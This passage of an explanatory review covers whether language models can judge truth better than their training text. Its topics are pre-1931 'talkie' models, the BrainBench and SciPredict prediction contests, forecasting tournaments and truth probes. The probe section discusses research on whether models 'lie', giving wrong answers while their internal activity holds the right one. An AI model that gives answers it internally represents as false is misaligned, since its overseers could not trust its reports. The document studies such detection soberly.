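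To study prediction, Levine and colleagues measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* were to talkie. They calculated surprise as the penalty used in pretraining, divided by the description's length in bytes. Surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This suggests that the model has little information about later events, but surprise is a poor measure of foresight. A sentence about an astronaut may be surprising because the word is rare in old text, even if the model would rate space travel as likely. A test of judgement would compare a claim with its denial in nearly the same words.

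Direct questions about the future gave mixed results. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answer about a second world war called one unlikely but mentioned the danger of lingering hatreds in Europe. Talkie also predicted that by 2026, steamships would link London and New York in ten days. Fast liners already crossed the Atlantic in about five days in 1930, so talkie was probably repeating a much older prediction instead of reasoning from its latest training text.

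Levine and colleagues came closer to testing invention. They gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few examples of Python programs and asked for new ones. The models solved some very simple problems. Given a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, one model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The models did far worse than models trained on the web, but they improved slowly with size.

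*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared talkie with its twin on questions about the years 1831 to 1930. Judged by the probabilities the models gave to the possible answers, talkie got 44% of the knowledge and inference questions right, and its twin got 34%. But the correct answers came from texts of the period, so a model asked to answer like an American encyclopedia of 1897 could score well by repeating that encyclopedia's mistakes. The test therefore measures how well a model fits the period, which is close to the opposite of rejecting what people believed then.

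In June 2026, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues released TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a training cutoff of 1913, described in *A Language Model from 1913*. They tested it on descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines. The descriptions began to get less predictable for TypewriterLM around the cutoff, but stayed about equally predictable for a modern model. The researchers also asked several historical models to explain events and give their dates. These tests measure what the models remember and whether later text leaked into their training data, but not whether they can judge a disputed claim.

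### Can these models invent theories?

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model on text up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, propose a general version of this test, in which an AI system would have to rediscover known breakthroughs.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried something similar with a model trained on text from before 1900. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Nature*, describes the results. Hla told the model about observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of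 light quanta. But it mostly failed, producing plausible phrases about physics without connecting them.

In *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, Francesco De Bernardis (2026) asked whether a model could come up with the idea of a moving Earth if the only astronomy it had read was from before Copernicus. He was interested in whether it could produce new ideas, and did not ask it to weigh the evidence for and against them. He first trained a model with 110 million parameters on 2,851 general texts, after filtering out passages on modern astronomy. He then trained it on works such as Ptolemy's *Almagest* and Aristotle's *On the Heavens*, and had another model classify 1,680 of its continuations.

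A moving Earth appeared in 8.3% of the model's continuations before training on the old astronomy and 5.7% afterwards. One continuation included the claim that "the whole earth moves on its axis" in an otherwise nonsensical passage. About 94% of the continuations were only partly coherent. Clearly geocentric answers also fell from 3.3% to 1.9%, while vague ones rose from 41% to 54%. The model seems to have picked up the old astronomers' cautious manner more than their conclusions.

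Even the mentions of a moving Earth may not have been new ideas. Aristotle and Ptolemy both describe and reject the view that the Earth moves, so the model could have learned it from them unless the filter removed those passages. Many of the general texts also came from later centuries, and the filter may have missed some indirect references. The old astronomy predated the telescope, so the model had none of the telescopic evidence that a reader in 1633 would have had.

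De Bernardis also trained a larger modern model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the old astronomy. The share of geocentric continuations rose from about 8% to 15%, mainly because the model wrote more often in an old style. Qwen's original training text almost certainly included modern astronomy, so the result shows how further training changes a model's writing, but it is weak evidence about what someone could have worked out at the time.

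Some researchers think language models will keep failing at invention. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that Einstein had too little data to find general relativity by spotting patterns, and that models can't leap to new premises. But he accepts that a modern model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's premises if it were given them. Judging an existing theory takes roughly the same ability, because the judge has to work out what the theory predicts and compare that with observations. So even if Zahavy is right about invention, a model might have been able to judge Galileo's claim.

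### Size, scans and leaks

Most of these models are too weak for us to learn much from their failures. Luo and colleagues gave several of them a set of hard school science questions, most with four options, so guessing gets about 25% right.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Earlier events recalled, with the right year | Hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (Hla) | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 5.6% | 23.9% |
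| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 6.2% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | not tested | 51.6% |

The recall scores are for post-trained versions, and the science scores are for base models. Some of the science questions may also concern later discoveries. Still, a model that does no better than guessing at school science would not discover relativity, even if language models in general can invent theories.

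There is also much less old text than new. Felin and Holweg estimate that leading models in early 2024 were trained on about 13 trillion tokens, 50 times as many as talkie. Old text exists only on paper, and the software that reads scanned pages makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30% as efficiently from such scans as from text that people had transcribed. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer software is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts. The talkie team also used only English text, although Planck, Einstein and many other physicists of the time published mainly in German.

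Leaks of later text cause the opposite problem by making successes hard to interpret. Facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency leaked into an earlier version of talkie, and some details of the Second World War and the United Nations leaked into the released version. 张 reports that the model sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. Such text can get into the training data when a library gives the wrong date for a book or a publisher adds a new introduction. Luo and colleagues traced one leak in TypewriterLM, about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a publication that started before 1913 and ran for decades. Their collection had dated every volume by the first one.

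The measured leaks are small. By a lenient standard that ignored dates, TypewriterLM could explain at most 0.6% of the events after its cutoff. But by the same standard it could explain only about 20% of the events before its cutoff, so its training text probably contains much that it can't recall on request. Even a small leak could have a large effect on a disputed question. If 0.01% of talkie's text came from after 1930, that would be 26 million tokens, or roughly 200 books. Later books mostly give the answer that was eventually accepted, so the leaked text would make the model more likely to give the right answer.

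Larger models would help with the first problem, but not with leaks. Levine and colleagues planned to release a model comparable to GPT-3 in summer 2026, and estimated they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT. In September 2026, *Time Machine Experiments* still listed talkie as one of the largest models of this kind.

### The missing experiment

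None of these experiments tested a model on claims that experts disputed at its cutoff and settled later. Continental drift would be a good example for a model with a 1930 cutoff. As *Quantum Abduction* (2025) recounts, Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass. He pointed to matching fossils and rocks on either side of oceans, but many geologists ridiculed the idea, partly because he could not explain what moved the continents. Geologists came to accept it about half a century later. Wegener was right that continents move but wrong about how, so the test would need to treat these as separate claims.

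It would also need dissenters who turned out to be wrong. In the 1920s, the physicist Dayton Miller reported signs of an ether, a substance supposed to carry light, and later physicists attributed his results to temperature changes. A model that always sided with the minority would be right about continental drift but wrong about Miller's ether. To avoid choosing too many dissenters who are famous for being right, historians could take every dispute in a sample of scientific reviews from the time, before looking up how each one ended.

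The researchers would then compare the model with the specialists of its day. Few people polled scientists in 1930, so the researchers would have to classify what specialists wrote in books and journals. The informative cases are those where the model and most specialists disagree. Suppose most specialists are right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no claims. If the model disagrees with them on 20 claims and is right on 13 of those, it scores 70 − 7 + 13 = 76. This would be weak evidence that the model is more accurate, because coin flips would get at least 13 of 20 right about 13% of the time. With 400 claims and the same proportions, the model would be right in 52 of 80 disagreements, and coin flips would do that well only about 0.5% of the time.

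The test should also score confidence, since doubt is often the right attitude to an open question. If most geologists in 1930 gave continental drift a 10% chance and the model gave it 40%, both would have wrongly considered it more likely false than true. But the squared error would be 0.9² = 0.81 for the geologists and 0.6² = 0.36 for the model.

To make the results easier to interpret, the researchers should check that a model of the same size trained on modern text gets most of the claims right. If it doesn't, the model being tested may simply be too small to understand them. The researchers should also ask the tested model about details that nobody knew at the cutoff, such as the magnetic stripes on the ocean floor that helped settle the dispute over continental drift. If it knows about these, they should drop the related claim.

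Finally, researchers could train the same model several times, with text cutoffs from 1910 to 1970, and measure how its confidence in continental drift changes as the evidence accumulates. If a model's confidence depends only on how many texts support a claim, as Felin and Holweg believe, it should rise later than geologists' confidence did, because the older books rejecting drift would still outnumber the newer ones accepting it. It should rise earlier than theirs did if the model can weigh the evidence better than its writers.

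## Have models predicted research results better than the experts?

Researchers can test a modern model on questions that its training text does not settle by asking it to predict results published after its training cutoff. The model can't have read the results, and the experts won't know them either if they haven't seen the papers and aren't allowed to search for them. The experts belong to the community that wrote the scientific literature in the training text, so a model that predicts better than they do has outperformed some of that text's writers in their own field. Popular opinion doesn't decide who is right, because a paper normally reports measurements.

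However, predictions in such a contest are scored against published results, some of which are wrong. Journals also prefer clear, positive findings, so a judge who had noticed this could gain a few points without knowing much about the subject.

### BrainBench

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) ran a contest of this kind, called BrainBench, in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They took 200 abstracts, the short summaries that open research papers, from the 2023 issues of the *Journal of Neuroscience*. For each one, neuroscientists wrote a second version that kept the background and methods but changed the main result. They might swap the roles of two brain regions, or turn "decreases" into "increases" and adjust other sentences to match. The judges had to pick the original.

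The human judges were 171 neuroscientists with an average of ten years in the field, and each judged nine pairs. For the models, the researchers calculated the perplexity of each version, which is e raised to the power of the average pretraining penalty per token, and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. A model was right when it predicted the text of the version with the real result better than the text of the version with the invented one.

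Guessing would give 50%. The fifteen models, all released in 2022 or 2023, averaged 81.4%, and the experts averaged 63.4%. Every model beat the experts' average. When Luo and colleagues counted only the fifth of human judgments with the highest self-rated expertise, accuracy rose to 66.2%. But that fifth included self-ratings as low as about 50 out of 100, so some of these people did not see themselves as specialists in the topic. BrainBench compares models with well-informed neuroscientists, and is weaker evidence about how models compare with the few people who work on each question.

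The models clearly beat the average expert, but they might not have beaten a vote among the experts, who each answered alone. By Condorcet's formula, a majority of 11 judges who are each right 63.4% of the time would be right about 82% of the time, which is as good as the models. That assumes independent errors and equally hard questions, so a real panel would probably need more members to do as well.

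Models and experts had difficulty with different pairs of abstracts. Luo and colleagues ranked the 200 pairs by difficulty for each model and for the experts. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.75 between two models but only 0.15 between a model and the experts. Part of this gap is noise, because about five expert judgments per pair are too few to measure difficulty well. But the experts' judgments did contain information that the models' lacked. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) reports that adding a human to a team of models improved the team's accuracy on BrainBench, even though the models were far better on their own. So the models did not meet Cunningham's most demanding standard, which is to do better than whoever does best on each question.

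Chat and instruction-tuned versions scored about three percentage points lower than their base models. Luo and colleagues suspect that training for conversation interferes with scientific inference. But further training on 1.3 billion tokens from neuroscience papers raised the score of Mistral, a model with 7 billion parameters, from 83% to 86%.

### Had the models seen the abstracts, or spotted the edits?

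A model would predict an original abstract more easily if that abstract had been in its training text. To check for this, Luo and colleagues compared each abstract's perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts it, with how well zlib, an ordinary compression program, could shrink it. Text that is hard to compress but easy for a model to predict has probably been memorised. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. This is weak evidence that the abstracts were new to the models, because papers known to be in some models' training text did not show the pattern either. The test seems to detect only text that was repeated many times in training.

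Two other checks for leaks are more convincing. Publication date made no difference to the models' scores, although they should have done better on papers from January 2023 than on those from October if early versions of some papers had leaked into the training text. Luo and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on a set of neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022 that included none of the test abstracts. The smallest model, with 124 million parameters, scored 63%, about the same as the experts, and the largest, with 774 million, scored 72%. Leaks can't explain those scores, although they could still account for some of the lead that models larger than these had over the experts.

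The models might also have been detecting edits rather than predicting results. Perplexity measures how natural a text is to the model, and an edited sentence may be slightly less natural than the original. Luo and colleagues tested the models on the changed sentences alone, without the background and methods, and accuracy fell sharply. It also fell when they replaced the surrounding sentences with ones from other abstracts in the same branch of neuroscience. If the models had relied on awkward wording in the changed sentences, they should have done nearly as well without the rest of the abstract.

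These controls don't rule out clues that depend on the whole abstract. An edit may clash slightly with a sentence the editor left unchanged, and removing the context also removes that clash. More importantly, scientists write the background of an abstract after they know the result. Someone who found that a brain region matters for memory will probably begin the abstract with memory. Experts could see these clues too, but a model may be better at using them. The controls show that the models combined information from across the abstract, but not how much of that information was about the brain.

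In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (Luo, Ramscar and Love, 2024), the team then trained three sizes of model on the neuroscience papers with every character reversed, so that "neuron" became "noruen", and tested them on reversed abstracts. These models did at least as well as models trained on normal text, and the larger ones beat the experts, although no person could learn neuroscience this way. The difficulty of the abstracts for the reversed models had a correlation of only 0.05 with their difficulty for the experts, compared with 0.13 for the forward models.

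This shows that a model can predict results better than people without reading the way they do. It doesn't show whether the models were detecting edits, because reversing the text would preserve signs of editing just as well as patterns in the science.

### SciPredict

Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) found models much less impressive in *SciPredict*. They wrote 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. In each question, specialists described the equipment, conditions and measurements, and asked what happened. One question concerns a compact device that produces a beam of cold rubidium atoms. About 40% of the questions were multiple choice, 32% asked for an answer in words and 28% asked for a number within an acceptable range.

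The fifteen models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 14% and 26% with web search turned off. A separate group of experts, three quarters of whom had doctorates, answered questions in their own subfields and scored about 20%. The best models beat the average expert by a few points. The weakest did little better than the roughly 10% to 13% that someone would score by guessing on the multiple-choice questions and getting everything else wrong. The experts scored 9% in chemistry, 23% in biology and 26% in physics.

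The experts were much better than the models at recognising which questions they could answer. Sehwag and colleagues had both rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy was about 20% whatever rating they gave, and their stated confidence didn't predict their accuracy any better.

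The 80% figure must come from a small share of the questions. If experts scored at least 5% at every rating and 20% overall, at most a fifth of their answers could have had the top rating. Even so, the ability to recognize which predictions are reliable matters a great deal, because a laboratory could safely skip an experiment whose result a good expert called obvious. It could not tell which of a model's predictions to trust.

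Models were also more accurate on the questions that experts rated as feasible to answer, so they had some of the relevant knowledge but could not tell where it applied. They also had trouble using that knowledge. When Sehwag and colleagues added background facts chosen by specialists, accuracy rose by about three points on average, and in most models part of the gain came from facts the model already knew. When the models wrote their own background notes first, accuracy usually fell.

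### Why do the two tests disagree?

Models scored far higher than experts on BrainBench, but the two scored about equally poorly on SciPredict. The tests differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

| | BrainBench | SciPredict |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Neuroscience, from one journal | 33 subfields of natural science |
| What the judge sees | Two versions of a whole abstract | A specialist's description of the experiment |
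| Type of answer | One of two options | Mostly words or numbers |
| How models answer | Lower perplexity | In writing |
| Models' confidence | Difference in perplexity | Rating from 1 to 5 |
| Models' accuracy | 81% on average | 14% to 26% |
| Experts' accuracy | 63% | About 20% |

We can estimate how much of the difference comes from the answer format. Suppose that a judge either knows a result or guesses. With two options, the experts' score of 63.4% would mean that they knew 27% of the results and guessed half of the other 73% correctly. The models would have known 63%. If they knew the same shares of SciPredict's answers, and each multiple-choice question had four options, the experts would score about 34% and the models about 67%. The format could therefore explain most of the experts' drop from 63% to 20%, but only a small part of the models' drop.

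This calculation treats recognising a result and producing it as the same skill, but models can often recognise answers they can't produce, as with the basketball scores. In SciPredict, nearly every model did worse when Sehwag and colleagues removed the options from the multiple-choice questions and asked for answers in words.

Another difference is that BrainBench read the models' probabilities directly, while SciPredict relied on what post-trained models wrote. On BrainBench, base models beat their chat versions, and accuracy rose with confidence, measured by the difference in perplexity. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that post-trained models are often overconfident. So SciPredict's flat confidence ratings may show that models are bad at reporting their uncertainty in words, rather than that they lack information about it.

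Clues in the text probably explain part of the gap too. Whoever wrote an abstract knew the result, and BrainBench's judges could read all of it. SciPredict's reviewers removed questions whose answer appeared in the description of the experiment, and aimed for difficult ones. BrainBench overstates how well models understand neuroscience if clues explain most of the gap, while SciPredict understates what models know if the form of the answer explains most of it. Researchers could test which explanation is right by turning SciPredict's questions into pairs of abstracts and scoring open models on them by perplexity.

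Both tests also used models that are now old. BrainBench's models are from 2023 or earlier, and SciPredict's newest came out around the end of 2025.

### Social-science experiments

We might expect models to do better in social science than with cold rubidium, because people have written far more about human behavior. In a typical survey experiment, researchers show different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 such experiments with 476 effects and about 105,000 American participants. They had GPT-4 answer as various kinds of Americans would after seeing each message, and used the difference between the simulated groups' answers as the predicted effect.

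GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, and they matched or beat those of human forecasters. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), the correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have read. It was low for experiments outside surveys and for differences between groups such as men and women. GPT-4 also systematically overestimated the effects. A high correlation doesn't rule out this kind of error, because predictions that were all twice the true effect would still correlate perfectly with it.

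Experiments in real settings such as shops and schools are a harder test. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 such experiments from well-known economics papers. The system did worse on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The model's training text may have included accounts of these well-known experiments, so the 78% figure is weaker evidence that it can predict results than a similar figure on new studies would be.

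Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked six models to forecast 1,459 effects from 36 papers whose results first appeared in 2026. She gave the models the detailed plans that economists had registered before running the experiments. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had a training cutoff at the end of April, so she scored it only on the 862 effects from papers released since May.

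Half of Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. On a school test with a standard deviation of 100 points, that is an error of about five points. Most of the effects were small, though, so even a lazy forecaster would often have been close. The average squared error shows what the model added:

| Method, for papers since May 2026 | Average squared error |
|---|---|
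| Always predict no effect | 0.040 |
| Predict the average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Some of the remaining error comes from chance variation in the experiments, which no forecaster could predict. On the questions where Vivalt could estimate this variation, subtracting it reduced Astra's error from 0.024 to 0.015.

Models in such a test may already have seen the results. Vivalt excluded papers whose findings had already appeared in talks, abstracts or news reports, and asked the models whether they remembered any results. The models reported remembering results from some of the excluded papers but from none of the 36 in the test. They also still predicted better than the simple rules when she removed the papers they had predicted best, up to about half of the total.

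Vivalt's models also estimated their own uncertainty much better than SciPredict's. For each effect, they gave a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges from five of the six models contained it 75% to 83% of the time, and wider ranges went with larger errors. Asking for a numerical range may measure a model's uncertainty better than asking for a rating from 1 to 5, but most of Vivalt's models were also newer, which could explain some of the difference.

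Vivalt's models beat simple rules, but they weren't compared with economists because no human forecasters answered her questions. In the survey experiments, GPT-4 at least matched human forecasters.

### Forecasts of world events

Entrants in forecasting tournaments predict elections, wars, prices and sports results before the outcomes are known. The leading AI systems search the news and often combine several models, so their success depends on more than what a model learned from its training text. But the tournaments do test how well these systems weigh evidence that people have written. Their rivals are also unusually skilled, and include superforecasters, the people with the best records in earlier tournaments.

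The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems on the same questions. A negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the standing on 1 December 2026.

| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
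| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap in summer 2026 was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the data are consistent with a modest lead for either side but not with the large human leads of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system. Pooling helped only when the judges were good. A team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08, much worse than the team of the best ten.

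AI has done better in other contests. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a field of hundreds. AI systems also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A single win in a field that size involves some luck, but luck is less likely to explain three of the top five places.

A third comparison has caused more argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores AI systems against superforecasters. Earlier in the year, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* estimated that AI would catch up around November 2026. By July, several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But the superforecasters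 had last made predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

*Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, adds that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. They normally do better when they work in teams and update. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but this is a fair objection to the claim of parity on ForecastBench. The reply also cites the professionals' large leads on Metaculus, but those leads had almost disappeared by the spring.

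Good Judgment's other objection is that AI systems may copy the prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events. Some of ForecastBench's questions come from these markets, and the systems can see the price. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026) checked the standings in August and found that 442 of the 527 entries had done worse than the price they were shown, and none of the rest was demonstrably better. With that many entries, about 26 would pass an ordinary 5% test by luck alone, so a single good score is weak evidence of skill. The superforecasters' median forecast did not demonstrably beat the price either. On these questions, the best AI systems have matched skilled humans, but neither has clearly improved on the market's pooled judgement.

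Performance on ordinary questions may also not carry over to questions about what would happen if a government adopted a policy. Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten) that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute still thought AI systems were worse than top superforecasters at such questions. Vivalt's results suggest that models can predict the effects of at least some interventions, though the models had detailed plans to work from.

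### Finding errors in published papers

A prediction counts as correct if it matches what scientists later published. A model that can tell true from false better than the people who wrote its training text should also detect errors in what they published. Some errors can be found without knowing the subject, by repeating a calculation. In 2024, a paper on flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils gave the safe daily limit for a 60-kilogram adult as 42,000 nanograms. The limit is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram, so the figure should have been 420,000, but the paper's authors and reviewers all missed the error.

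*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of these errors, and only 6% of the errors it reported were on the list. The 6% may understate its accuracy, since some of the other errors it reported could have been real mistakes that nobody had recorded. OpenAI released o3 in early 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of what models can do in late 2026.

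The original reviewers missed all of the errors and o3 found a fifth of them, but this comparison is unfair to the reviewers because the researchers chose only papers whose errors the reviewers had missed. A fair test would give models and new reviewers the same mix of sound and flawed papers, and count false alarms as well as errors found.

Mistakes in the evidence itself are harder to find than mistakes in arithmetic. A model that is good at predicting papers will assign a high probability to a false result if everyone in the field expected it. If the result was unexpected, the low probability could be a reason to repeat the experiment, but the model would assign a low probability to a real discovery too.

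## Do models represent truth separately from what they say?

If Yudkowsky's comparison with an actress is right, a model that reproduces people's mistakes might still represent internally which statements are mistakes. Since 2022, researchers have looked for such representations with truth probes, the kind of classifier that Slocum and colleagues used to examine implanted facts.

### How a truth probe works

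A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. Researchers usually work with the list for the last token of a statement, because it can contain information about all the words before it. In Llama 3.3 70B, this list has 8,192 numbers. The researchers run hundreds of statements labelled true or false through the model, save the lists from one layer, and fit a classifier that predicts each label from the list alone.

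Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a standard form of probe:

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the list for one statement, μ is the average list over all the training statements, and w is a list of weights. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and σ turns the total into a probability. We can picture w as a direction, where the further a statement lies along it, the more probable the probe rates it to be true.

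*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) finds w in a simple way, by subtracting the average list for false statements from the average list for true ones. Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. Then w is (2, 0) and, if there are as many true statements as false ones, μ is (2, 1). A new statement at (2.8, 4) gets a total of 2 × 0.8 + 0 × 3 = 1.6, which gives a probability of 83%. The second number doesn't affect the total because its average is the same for true and false statements.

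The important test of a probe is whether it works on new topics. A probe fitted to statements about cities may have learned something about geography, but geography can't explain its success if it also separates true from false statements about Spanish vocabulary. Researchers often report the result as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe scores every false statement above every true one.

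### Searching without labels

People have to supply the labels, and they may be wrong or unable to check. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore looked for a direction without using any. They turned each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They then searched for a probe whose probabilities for the two, p⁺ and p⁻, add up to 1, with one of them close to 0. Their method, contrast-consistent search, minimises the average over all pairs of

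(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises a probe for giving 50% to everything, which would satisfy the first. The penalty is then 0.25 per pair, compared with 0.01 for probabilities of 90% and 10%. Burns and colleagues also adjusted the activity so that the probe could not simply learn whether a statement ended in "Yes" or "No".

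Reversing all the probabilities satisfies the formula equally well, just as you could not tell from the agreement between the almanac, the newspaper and the blog whether they were mostly right or mostly wrong. Burns and colleagues counted whichever reading, original or reversed, was more accurate, so the score could not fall below 50%.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe fitted with labels. In one model, UnifiedQA, a prompt full of wrong answers lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that a model could give a wrong answer while its internal activity still indicated the right one. But the misleading prompt mostly had little effect on the other models, and many of the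 questions were about things writers are unlikely to hold false beliefs about, such as whether a film review was positive.

### Truth, likelihood and confidence

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark studied simpler statements, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", in three Llama 2 models. In the two larger models, probes trained on statements comparing numbers classified statements about Spanish words as true or false with over 95% accuracy.

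They also checked whether the probes were detecting how likely a statement was to appear in text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model rates France as the most probable country, which makes the sentence false. Among negated statements about Spanish words, true statements tended to be less probable, with a correlation of −0.89 between truth and log probability. Probes fitted to likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on statements like these, so the truth probes must have detected something other than likelihood.

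Marks and Tegmark then added a truth direction to the largest model's activity for false statements, which moved the model 81% of the way towards treating them as true. Subtracting the direction from its activity for true statements moved it 95% of the way towards treating them as false. So the model used information along this direction when it judged statements. However, adding a direction fitted to likely text moved the model 68% of the way towards treating false statements as true. The test used ordinary Spanish translations, where true statements are also likely ones, so it separates truth from likelihood less well than the sorting test does.

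Some researchers took the higher accuracy of probes as a sign that models lie. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined the disagreements one by one in two small models. The results for GPT-J were:

| Questions | Model's own answers | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| General yes-or-no questions | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| School science | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
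| True and false claims | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

In most disagreements, either the probe or the model was unsure. Cases where the model was confidently wrong and the probe confidently right were common only for the true and false claims, where the probe also made many mistakes. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration.

The comparison also favoured the probes, because they had been trained on labelled examples and the models had not. When Liu and colleagues trained the other model, GPT2-XL, on the questions, its answers beat its probe by 6.9 points on school science and 4.0 points on the claims, though the probe still led by 1.7 points on the general questions. A probe may therefore beat a model's answers only because the model has not been trained on the task.

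### What else could a probe be tracking?

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a change as simple as negating a statement could make probes fail. They fitted probes to a Llama model's activity on statements about animals, companies and other subjects. On scientific facts, a subject not used in the fitting, the probes told true statements from false ones with 81% to 83% accuracy. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Contrast-consistent search did no better than 57% on these facts and their negations, because it usually learned which statements contained a negation.

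Better training data might fix this, but Levinstein and Herrmann also had a deeper objection. We can confidently label only statements that nobody seriously disputes, so a probe that sorts them perfectly might be tracking whether a statement is commonly believed, easy to verify online or accepted by scientists, rather than whether it is true. Mistakes in the labels make this worse. One widely used collection counts "Humans have five senses" as true, though people also have a sense of balance, so a probe for truth would score worse on that statement than a probe for common belief.

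Searching without labels doesn't avoid the problem. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the formula perfectly. The property could be whether most people would answer yes, or whether the question contains an even number of letters. Let f be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest, and set p⁺ = f and p⁻ = 1 − f. The first term is then (f − f)² = 0. The second is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0.

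The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that the method will find them. So Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. When the prompts instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes recovered her opinion rather than the tone of the review.

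In a subtler version, Alice always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search predicted her wrong answers about companies, while doing well on other topics. The researchers caution that the probe in the simpler Alice test may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" matched the one before it. Probes fitted with labels worked well throughout, so the model's activity did contain the right answers, but the search had no way to pick them out.

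A good predictor of text should represent many people's opinions. A representation of what astrologers believe helps a model continue an astrologer's article, and Farquhar and colleagues expect models to have similar representations for political groups, cultures and famous people. Each set of opinions can be consistent, so adding more consistency tests won't necessarily single out the truth.

### Do probes carry over to new kinds of statement?

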